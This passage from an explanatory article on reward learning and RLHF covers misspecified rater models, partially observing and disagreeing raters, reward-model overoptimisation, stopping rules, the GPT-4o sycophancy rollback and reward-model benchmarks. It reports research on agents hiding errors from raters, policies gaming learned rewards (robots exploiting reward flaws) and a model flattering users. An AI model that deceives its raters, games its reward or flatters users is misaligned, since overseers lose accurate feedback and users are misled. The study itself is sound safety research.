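| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if every action stays possible and the best ones stay likeliest | A wrong noise level |
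| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

Assuming the wrong noise level is harmless because it only rescales the learned reward. If the instructor is twice as consistent as the learner assumes, the learned rewards are twice as large, but their order doesn't change.

None of the models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about what actions lead to. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that even a small error can do a lot of damage. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale where 0 means the same ranking of policies and 1 means opposite rewards. However close the assumed discount factor is to the true one, the distance between the learned reward and the true reward can be about 0.5.

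The cause is potential shaping. Suppose the instructor's discount factor is 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.89. As before, the tunnel returns 2.5 immediately, while the bridge gives 1 and then 2. The learner could settle on a reward of 90 for reaching the bridge and −98 for leaving it:

| Discount factor | Return over the bridge | Return through the tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89, assumed | 90 − 0.89 × 98 = 2.78 | 2.5 |
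| 0.9, true | 90 − 0.9 × 98 = 1.8 | 2.5 |

This reward explains why the instructor takes the bridge, but a car that plans with the correct discount factor will take the tunnel. The example works only if the rewards are far larger than the differences between routes. Engineers who can rule out such rewards are safer, though Skalse and Abate warn that the engineers must not rule out the true reward as well.

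Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They also find that a tiny bias can ruin the inference, but their construction places the bias on exactly the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Under an assumption called strong log-concavity, they prove that

average squared error in the reward weights ≤ (2/c) × divergence between real and assumed behaviour

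where the divergence is the KL divergence averaged over the states people visit. If c is 1 and the divergence is 0.02, the squared error averages at most 0.04, so a typical error is at most 0.2. Halving the divergence halves the bound on the squared error. In simulations with several biases, and in a lunar-landing game with human players, small errors in the model likewise led to small errors in the reward.

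The two groups disagree mainly because of c, which measures how sharply behaviour responds to the reward weights. If behaviour barely responds to the weight on staying off the pavement, c is tiny or zero. With c at 0.0001, the bound in the example rises from 0.04 to 400. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward fits best, which rules out the shaping that Skalse and Abate's result depends on. Their guarantee is therefore useful where the demonstrations already identify the reward, but is of little use where several rewards fit.

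*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees that the learned reward transfers about as well as the expert's own behaviour if a single reward close to the true one explains that behaviour in every environment. This guarantee doesn't cover the instructor who overestimates jams. A value of −17 for a jam is far from the true −2, and it can't explain the choice of the tunnel when jams occur on fewer than 10% of days. If they occurred on 5% of days, this value would make the bridge worth 2, more than the tunnel, but an instructor who still expected jams on half of all days would take the tunnel.

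### Raters who see only part of what happened

RLHF similarly assumes that the people who compare outputs judge what happened, although they can only judge what they think happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an AI agent that installs software while a human rater reads the log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the log has no entry for a package, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure.

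In an illustrative case, half of all installations fail. A successful installation is worth 10, a failure with a visible error −5, a hidden failure −8, and skipping the package 0. When an entry is missing from the log, the rater thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure and a 75% chance that the agent skipped the package, so the rater values the log at 0.25 × (−8) + 0.75 × 0 = −2.

| Policy | True average | Average as it looks to the rater |
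|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 4 |

RLHF learns the right-hand column, so it trains the agent to hide errors. The rater is honest and consistent, a second rater with the same beliefs would agree, and more comparisons would only measure the 4 more precisely. The agent would show errors only if the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above 62.5%, because the rater would then rate a missing entry below an error message.

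Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The policy looks better to the rater than the truly best policy does, and it makes the rater overestimate results more. A rater who is too suspicious causes the opposite problem, overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value to avoid being underrated. For example, if a successful installation normally leaves no trace and the rater suspects that the agent skipped it, the agent learns to print a long log that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that when each log depends only on what happened, and RLHF prefers a policy that isn't truly the best, that policy has at least one of these two faults.

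One remedy is to model what raters believe when they read a log. In four small simulated tests, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version given the rater's exact beliefs found it in three. That version failed in the fourth test because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent used the hiding command. The rater's comparisons therefore determine only the average value of the two kinds of success, and a reward function that strongly favours success with the command fits them perfectly.

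If no such ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. The engineers still have to know roughly what each rater believes, and for a complicated task, raters may have no beliefs about most of what the agent did.

### Raters who disagree

Even raters who see everything may want different things, but the reward model gives each response a single score. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Each rater reports their preferences accurately, and the engineers sample all pairs equally often. A wins both its comparisons 60% to 40%, so a majority vote on each pair would choose A, but the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first.

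The reason lies in how training sets the scores. The slope of the loss with respect to A's score is proportional to

(A's predicted win rates, added over its opponents) − (A's actual win rates, added over its opponents)

Training stops improving the fit when this is zero for every response. Each response's average predicted win rate then equals its actual one:

- A beats B with 60% of raters and C with 60%, for an average of 60%.
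- B beats A with 40% and C with 100%, for an average of 70%.
- C beats A with 40% and B with none, for an average of 20%.

A higher score means a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so B must have the highest score. With C's score set to 0, the best fit gives A about 1.24 and B about 1.55.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
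| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The average win rate is called the Borda count, after an eighteenth-century voting rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by Borda count whenever the answers depend on something missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity. The theorem assumes unlimited data and uniformly sampled pairs. More data can't change the result, because it only brings the observed shares closer to 60%, 60% and 100%, and those shares put B first. A larger network can't change it either, since the model could already give each response any score.

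The learned ranking depends on which pairs people see. If more than half of the comparisons are between A and B, and the other two pairs share the rest equally, A comes first, though nobody has changed their mind. The majority could also get A by lying. If they claimed to rank C above B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win with 60%.

Putting B first may be better, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of raters like A least. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this as a tendency to favour compromises over responses backed by a narrow majority. But the count ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. If including the information is 1 point worse for 80% of users and 20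 points better for the other 20%, it is 3.2 points better on average but loses 80% of comparisons.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that RLHF respects pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. But a single label can't record a 60–40 split. If three randomly chosen people each labelled one of the three pairs, the fit would rank A first 36% of the time and B first 40% of the time, with a three-way tie otherwise.

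*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that pairwise choices alone can't in general identify the different types of rater, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. For example, if half the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly and B is a compromise. The pairwise data are the same if half rank them B, C, A and the other half A, C, B, but then B is the most divisive option.

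Siththaranjan and colleagues instead train a reward model to estimate a spread of scores for each response. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels showing which was which. The model detected the conflict, and penalising responses with a wide spread made it much less likely to score the harmful answers that jailbreak prompts elicit above harmless ones.

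## How can a reward model pass its held-out test and still produce bad behaviour?

Even if the raters see everything, agree with one another and never make a mistake, a reward model trained on their comparisons can match nearly all of the held-out labels and still teach a policy to behave badly. The held-out comparisons are a sample of what the starting policy writes. The next stage of training pushes the policy towards whatever responses the reward model scores highest, and those responses may have been rare or absent in the sample.

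The training itself causes this distribution shift. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi explain in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) that after enough optimisation, the reward model is scoring responses unlike any in its training data. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which the policy drifts to where the reward model is less reliable and further optimisation amplifies the errors there.

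### A mistake in one answer out of 1,000

Suppose one in every 1,000 of a language model's answers cites a study that doesn't exist. People would rank these answers last, but the reward model scores them highest because they look well researched. It ranks all other answers correctly.

About 0.2% of random answer pairs (1 − 0.999²) include an invented study, so the held-out accuracy is about 99.8%. A test set of 1,000 pairs contains about two such pairs on average, and roughly one test set in seven contains none. If the labels were also right only 73% of the time, the two errors would be hard to spot among about 270 other disagreements between the model and the labels.

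The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n answers and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. Here the selected answer contains an invented study whenever at least one of the n answers does, which has probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. Suppose the true rewards of ordinary answers are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An answer with an invented study has a true reward of −10, but the reward model scores it 10.

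| How the answer is chosen | Share with an invented study | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.1% | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Best of 16 | 1.6% | 1.90 | 1.58 |
| Best of 32 | 3.2% | 2.32 | 1.69 |
| Best of 100 | 9.5% | 3.22 | 1.32 |
| Best of 1,000 | 63% | 7.51 | −5.13 |
| Full optimiser | 100% | 10 | −10 |

The reward model and its accuracy are the same in every row. At first, picking the best of several ordinary answers helps more than an occasional invented study hurts, so the true reward rises. The true reward peaks at about 35 candidates and then falls, while the learned reward keeps rising.

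Held-out accuracy weights each mistake by how often it occurs in the starting policy's answers. Optimisation favours the answers with the highest scores, so a mistake among those answers matters far more than its frequency suggests. Another reward model might also be wrong on 0.2% of pairs, but only on pairs that people consider almost equally good. A policy trained on that model would do well. Both models are 99.8% accurate, so an engineer can't tell from the test which one they have.

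### Accurate rewards and failed robots

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports failures of this kind in three simulated tasks. In the first, Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target. In the second, a robot feeds a person with a spoon, and in the third, a robot scratches an itch on a person's arm.

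For each task, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward and recorded it with anywhere from none to all of its actions replaced by random ones. They compared each of 324 recordings with every other and labelled the resulting 52,326 preferences using the true reward. They stopped training the reward model when the validation loss had not improved for ten epochs, the patience rule described earlier. The test set had 1,770 pairs from 60 other recordings. They then trained a new policy on the learned reward for a million steps.

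| | Reacher | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's test accuracy | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success rate, policy trained on the true reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Success rate, policy trained on the learned reward | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| Learned reward earned by the first policy | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |
| Learned reward earned by the second policy | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |

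The last two rows show that the fault was in the learned reward, not the policy training. If the training had merely failed to find good behaviour, the new policy would have earned less of the learned reward than the policy trained on the true reward. It earned more in all three tasks, so the optimiser had found behaviour that scored higher on the learned reward than doing the task properly.

The same check gave the opposite result for a simulated two-legged runner. Under the reward learned from 52,326 preferences, the policy trained on the true reward scored 816 and the new policy scored 191. The new policy also ran badly, but the policy training was at fault.

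In the feeding task, the reward model learned to favour a low position coordinate instead of a small distance from the mouth. Nearly all of the recorded spoons approached from in front of the face, where both measures rank positions identically. For example, a spoon 2 cm in front of the mouth, at +2, is closer and has a lower coordinate than one 10 cm in front, at +10. But a spoon 20 cm behind the mouth, at −20, has a lower coordinate than either, despite being farther away. The learned reward therefore led the robot to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

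In Reacher, joint speed was slightly correlated with the true reward in the recordings, and the reward model gave a small bonus for speed. The reward model correctly ranked recordings of a folded arm below recordings of an arm that reached the target. But the trained policy folded its arm and spun it very fast, in states that the recordings didn't contain, and the speed bonus outweighed everything else. The scratching robot learned to turn the last section of its arm in circles near the itch because the reward model put too much weight on the movements of two joints.

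Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved results on the Reacher task. It did not help on the feeding task, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward does depend on.

More data helped in some cases. The feeding robot's success rate rose from 6% with 780 preferences to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326, and test accuracy also rose. In Reacher, going from the smallest dataset to the largest raised test accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6% and the success rate from 4% to 10%, but the average true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. Accuracy was even less useful when the preferences were noisy. Some models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than models that had 98.5% accuracy and were trained on less data.

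The researchers then measured how far the learned rewards were from the true one, using the distance proposed in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. The result depends on which states one uses for the comparison, so they computed it both for the recordings and for the states that the policies visited during training. In this table from the feeding task, lower is better:

| Labels used to train the reward model | Distance on the recordings | Distance on states visited in policy training |
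|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward on the recordings but further from it in the states that mattered for the policy. Likewise, the larger network was closer than the smaller one on the recordings but further off in those states. These differences are small and come from a few runs, but they fit the rest of the evidence.

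Omitting a relevant feature from the reward model's input harmed performance the most. In a separate comparison on the feeding task, the robot succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model could observe the food and 4% when it couldn't. In the second case, the robot spilled the food and then brought the empty spoon to the person's mouth. A policy that also couldn't observe the food, but was trained on the true reward, succeeded 99% of the time, so the failure came from the information missing from the reward model rather than from the policy.

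Chance also affects whether a reward model learns the right feature. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid worlds in which an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops, so in recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal, still water predicts success. They trained each method with five random seeds, and the average results depended mainly on how many of the five learned rewards relied on the wrong feature. On one task with lava, standard RLHF had an average return of 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8, because only some runs learned the goal.

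### How true reward rises and falls

Tien and colleagues compared finished policies. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how language models change during optimisation. Asking people to judge the policy at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated this "gold" model's scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. They optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning, and scored its responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

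They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy, in units called nats. For best-of-n sampling it has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is 1.8 nats for best-of-16 and 5.9 for best-of-1,000. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the true reward well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

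α determines the gain and β determines the loss that eventually exceeds it. Both depend on the proxy and the method. The researchers chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

For best-of-n sampling, the slope of the true reward is α − 2βd, so the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is a true reward of 1 at d = 2, or 4 nats, which is about best-of-150. At d = 4 the entire gain is gone, and beyond that the policy is worse than when it started.

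For reinforcement learning, the slope of the true reward is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the true reward peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.72 (7.4 nats) and falls back to zero when d = 7.39 (about 55 nats). In practice, nobody can work out the peak in advance from the learned reward alone, because estimating α and β requires measurements of the true reward.

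Random errors in the proxy would not be enough to produce the fall in true reward. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Responses that score 2 points above average on the proxy will then average only 1 point above average in true reward, but a higher score still predicts a better response. Gao and colleagues think the main cause of the fall is that the relationship between the two rewards stops holding outside the training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

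Gao and colleagues illustrate this with answers to the riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten candidates, the proxy picked "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and the gold model scored at 0.48. From 100 candidates, it picked an answer about a tornado, which scored 0.90 with the proxy and −0.34 with the gold model. From 30,000, it picked a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge, so the gold model is also an imperfect stand-in for people. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, so a real policy could go wrong sooner than these curves suggest.

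A plateau in the learned reward is an unreliable signal for when to stop training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the learned reward kept rising after the true reward had peaked. In the example with invented studies, it doesn't level off until every answer cites one, so an engineer who waited for a plateau would stop in the worst row of the table. The learned reward can also level off too early, for instance because the learning rate has decayed, while the true reward could still improve. One would expect the learned reward to rise on both sides of the peak in true reward, and it can be flat on either side.

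The proxy's held-out loss was somewhat useful. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons had a loss close to that of random guessing, and optimising against them achieved little. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size. But all of these proxies came from one family and were trained on the same kind of data, so it remains unclear how well accuracy ranks reward models in general.

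### Larger models and newer methods

These experiments are four years old, and their largest policy had 6 billion parameters, but the same pattern has since appeared in many settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls the pattern remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

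*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training of a reasoning model with about 660 billion parameters. The developers trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 preference pairs for a single epoch. They kept the preferred and rejected responses similar in overall length so that the reward model wouldn't simply learn to reward length. When they trained a policy on it, the reward went up while performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, went down. They therefore used preference rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning. The rest of the stage relied on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where fixed rules can check the answers.

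The developers noticed the problem because they had a measure of performance that didn't depend on the reward model. Such a measure is harder to find for writing, which the paper names as a task for which reliable rewards are difficult to build.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, RLHF's usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy worked like early stopping. It made the true reward level off sooner but did not change the true reward at a given distance from that policy. The penalty also allowed a higher learned reward at each distance, which widened the gap between the learned and true rewards. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

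A limit on KL divergence protects poorly against a rare mistake with a very high score. A policy that cites an invented study in every answer is only log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from the starting policy, and 1 nat is enough to raise the share of such answers to 22%. A penalty can also give way suddenly. The policy that best trades off learned reward against the penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

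(starting probability) × exp(learned reward / β)

Here β is the weight on the penalty and is unrelated to the β in the fitted curves. About 12% of the answers cite an invented study when β = 2, compared with 93% when β = 1.

The safe distance also varies between setups. Wolf and colleagues trained policies with 410 million parameters, and the first round of training collapsed only beyond about 200 nats. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters using a method that rewards varied output and has no penalty for leaving the starting policy. At similar KL divergences, the 2.8-billion-parameter model was severely overoptimised and the other two had not collapsed. RLHF with a KL penalty stayed stable in the same study, so the penalty is worth having, but an engineer can't assume that a limit that worked for one model will work for the next.

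Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the limit should depend on the amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of the possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the KL limit and p the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt, then

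gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The reasoning is that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the policy has no information about the others. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 log N) above the average, so the data can support only a limited gain.

With p = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, the second term in the minimum is log 2,001, or 7.6. The gain can't exceed 3.9σ, even if the KL limit is raised above 7.6 nats. A million comparisons would justify a limit of 9.9 nats and raise the bound on the gain to 4.5σ. Each tenfold increase in data justifies only about 2.3 more nats.

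In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from 600 to 300,000 of them. The highest true reward reached on new prompts grew in line with √(log M), which accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation. The formula held even when about a third of the labels were wrong.

This is good evidence that more data lets one optimise further, with sharply diminishing returns. It is less useful for deciding when to stop a particular run. Aouad and colleagues found each peak by looking at the true reward, and they selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy. The p in the formula is also a simplified quantity that an engineer would struggle to estimate.

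Tien and colleagues tried a different penalty on their robots, using a discriminator to keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. Performance got even worse because the policy also learned to exploit the discriminator's errors.

### Stopping on an outside measurement

Early stopping works better when the stopping signal comes from something other than the reward being optimised. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) stopped training when a detector found signs that the policy was exploiting flaws in the reward model, known as reward hacking. For a model with 7 billion parameters, GPT-4 judged the resulting responses better than those from training with a KL penalty. The paper's explanation is that the penalty also restricts useful changes to the policy.

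Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, compared stopping rules in a simulator of a computing service where many customers fine-tune models. Each simulated RLHF run either overoptimised or improved to the end, and the rules had to tell which was which:

| Stopping rule | Overoptimising runs stopped | Other runs stopped | Share of stopped runs that were overoptimising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway through every RLHF run | 100% | 64.5% | 57.1% |
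| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% | 57.0% |
| Evaluation score falls twice in a row | 99.3% | 1.5% | 98.3% |

As evidence that a run is overoptimising, a plateau in training loss has a likelihood ratio of 0.383 / 0.247, or about 1.6. Even that overstates its value, because only 57% of the runs stopped by the plateau rule were overoptimising, which is no better than stopping every RLHF run without looking at any curve. By comparison, two falls in the evaluation score have a likelihood ratio of about 66.

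Zhang and colleagues designed the simulated curves so that the loss levelled off at a similar point in both kinds of run and the evaluation score followed the policy's real quality, apart from some random noise. The size of the difference therefore partly reflects their assumptions. The simulation does show that the details of a stopping rule matter. Stopping after a single fall ended many more runs, some probably because of noise, and when the rule waited for four falls it hardly ever triggered. Evaluations took place every 15% of the way through a run, and when they took place every 30% instead, the rule saved less than 1% of the planned computation.

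Stopping too late can also harm later rounds of training. Wolf and colleagues repeated RLHF four times, with new comparisons each round. When they started each round from the previous round's policy, later rounds failed to repair a policy that was already badly overoptimised. Restarting from the original policy each time was more reliable, but it discarded whatever the policy had learned in earlier rounds.

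However, an outside measurement only helps if it measures the right thing. If the evaluation misses the same problems as the reward model, its score will keep rising too.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

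The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour responses that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

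Before the launch, the offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares a new version with the existing one, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the model because it gave more weight to the evaluation and A/B test results than to the testers' concerns, which it later called the wrong decision.

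This case shows how, outside a simulator, a model with a problem can still get good evaluation results. None of OpenAI's deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy, so a sycophantic model could pass them about as easily as any other. OpenAI did not publish the held-out accuracy of its reward models, so the case can't show that an accurate reward model caused the sycophancy.

The A/B test failed for a different reason. It relied on measures that a flattering model can do well on, such as thumbs-up clicks, preferences between responses and patterns of use. The reward that had helped cause the problem had the same weakness. Users in the test were talking to the new model itself, so they were judging the same kind of responses that the policy would give after launch. Adding more users would have made the result more precise but no better at detecting flattery.

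By the Sunday after the launch, two days of wider use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and block future launches over qualitative concerns even when the A/B results looked good.

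## Do reward-model scores predict how the trained language model turns out?

Cases like these show that an accurate reward model can produce a bad policy, but not how often this happens. To find out, researchers have to train policies on many reward models and compare the results with the reward models' earlier scores. Developers need the answer because they usually choose between reward models by accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of comparisons with known answers. Testing a reward model this way takes far less compute than training a policy on it.

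### Ten reward models that take turns as the truth

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same comparisons but flipped a different share of the labels for each. They treated each of the ten in turn as the true reward and the other nine as attempts to learn it, which gave 90 pairs of a true reward and a learned one.

For each pair, they measured accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, and optimised a policy against the learned reward. They scored the policy by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

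share achieved = (true reward of this policy − true reward at the start) / (true reward of a policy trained on the truth − true reward at the start)

If the starting policy scores 2 on the true reward, training on the true reward would raise that score to 6, and training on the learned reward raises it to 5, then training on the learned reward produces 3/4 of the improvement that training on the true reward would.

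The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two measures put the reward models in the same order, and 0 that the orders are unrelated.

In the same experiment, Kendall's τ between reward-model accuracy and policy quality was 0.66 for best-of-n and 0.47 for PPO. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The more accurate of two reward models therefore gave the better policy about 83% of the time with best-of-n and 73% with PPO. Higher accuracy is evidence that a reward model is the better choice of the two, with a likelihood ratio of nearly 5 for best-of-n and 2.7 for PPO.

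These figures probably overstate how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the trained policy's quality. The ten reward models differed only in how many random labelling errors they had learned from, whereas real ones also make systematic errors, and developers often have to choose between models of similar quality. Even in this experiment, equally accurate reward models could lead to quite different policies. When one model served as the true reward, that reward hardly fell as n increased in best-of-n sampling, but when another did, it fell noticeably for nearly every learned reward.

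Accuracy would be enough if the only errors were independent noise, as in the earlier example where half of any gain in learned reward was also a gain in true reward. If d is that share, the relationship Wen and colleagues derive is equivalent to

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d) / π

Accuracy is 75% when d is 1/2 and 90% when d is about 0.90. The real results included outliers far from this curve, so the reward models' errors were not just noise of this kind.

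How well a reward model's accuracy predicts results depends on the prompts and responses used to measure it. With best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with results on mathematics, compared with at most 0.34 for accuracy on other kinds of prompt. With PPO, the correlation for mathematics prompts was only 0.15, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt affects results on the others. Testing on the policy's own responses did not consistently improve prediction. The quality of the responses mattered more. Accuracy in comparing middling responses with poor ones predicted best-of-n results well, while accuracy in comparing good responses with middling ones was a better predictor for PPO, which pushes the policy further.

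Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. The best of several alternative measures reached 0.68 for best-of-n and 0.69 for PPO. But ranking five responses takes more labelling than comparing two. When Wen and colleagues fixed the number of pairwise comparisons and simulated labelling errors, extra responses helped predict best-of-n results, up to a point, but gave no significant advantage for PPO.

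### Benchmarks checked against finished models

In that experiment, a reward model served as the ground truth. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used human judgements instead. The language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine existing reward models scored them. For each reward model, the researchers paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with another of the 16, then trained a copy of the language model on these pairs. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the language model to comparisons without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. They put the trained copies on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes.

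The best policy scored 1216 and the worst 1172, compared with 1178 for the model before this training. On the site's Elo-like scale, that 44-point gap means the best would win about 56% of comparisons with the worst. Four of the nine reward models produced policies that scored slightly below the original model, though within the margin of error. A reward model with 20 billion parameters produced a policy that scored 1173, while a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family produced one that scored 1204.

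Accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of these scores among the measures Frick and colleagues tried, with a Pearson correlation of 0.77 (1 would be a perfect increasing linear relationship). With only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for such a correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Picking the best of many measures after seeing the results also tends to inflate the correlation. It rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues judged each reward model by its weaker categories of prompt instead of its average, which makes sense if training can exploit any weakness.

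Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the outcome. Frick and colleagues had chosen reward models that already did well on it, so the remaining differences in score may have meant little. Developers may also have tuned their models to the benchmark. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) raise this possibility in *RewardBench 2* because scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed less closely for other developers' models than for those Malik's team had trained.

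Their replacement benchmark mostly uses prompts that had not been public, and usually requires the reward model to pick the one correct response out of four. They tested 113 reward models on it, then had each one choose the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven standard tests of language models. The Pearson correlation between the benchmark score and the quality of the chosen responses was 0.87. This correlation is strong, but the two tasks are very similar. In both, the reward model picks from finished responses and has no influence on how the policy writes them.

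The results were different with PPO. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a policy that started with an average score of 54.1 on nine tests. The weakest reward models gave poorer results, but every reasonably good one brought the policy to around 60, whether the reward model's own benchmark score was 49.8 or 68.5. The benchmark score therefore helped identify poor reward models but was little help in choosing among the decent ones. For each run, the researchers reported the best checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) across various training settings, so the results would not show whether a policy got worse later.

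That levelling-off applied only to reward models that matched the policy. The policy came from Tulu 3, a family of models built on Llama 3.1. Reward models built from Llama 3.1 Instruct, a different descendant of the same base model, often failed to improve the policy despite top benchmark scores. Results also dropped when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues describe accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF training. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own model instead of downloading the reward model.

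(The same experiments cast some doubt on the usual practice of stopping reward-model training after one epoch. Eight of the eighteen best reward models they trained had gone through the data twice, and several of those that did well in PPO had trained for more than one epoch.)

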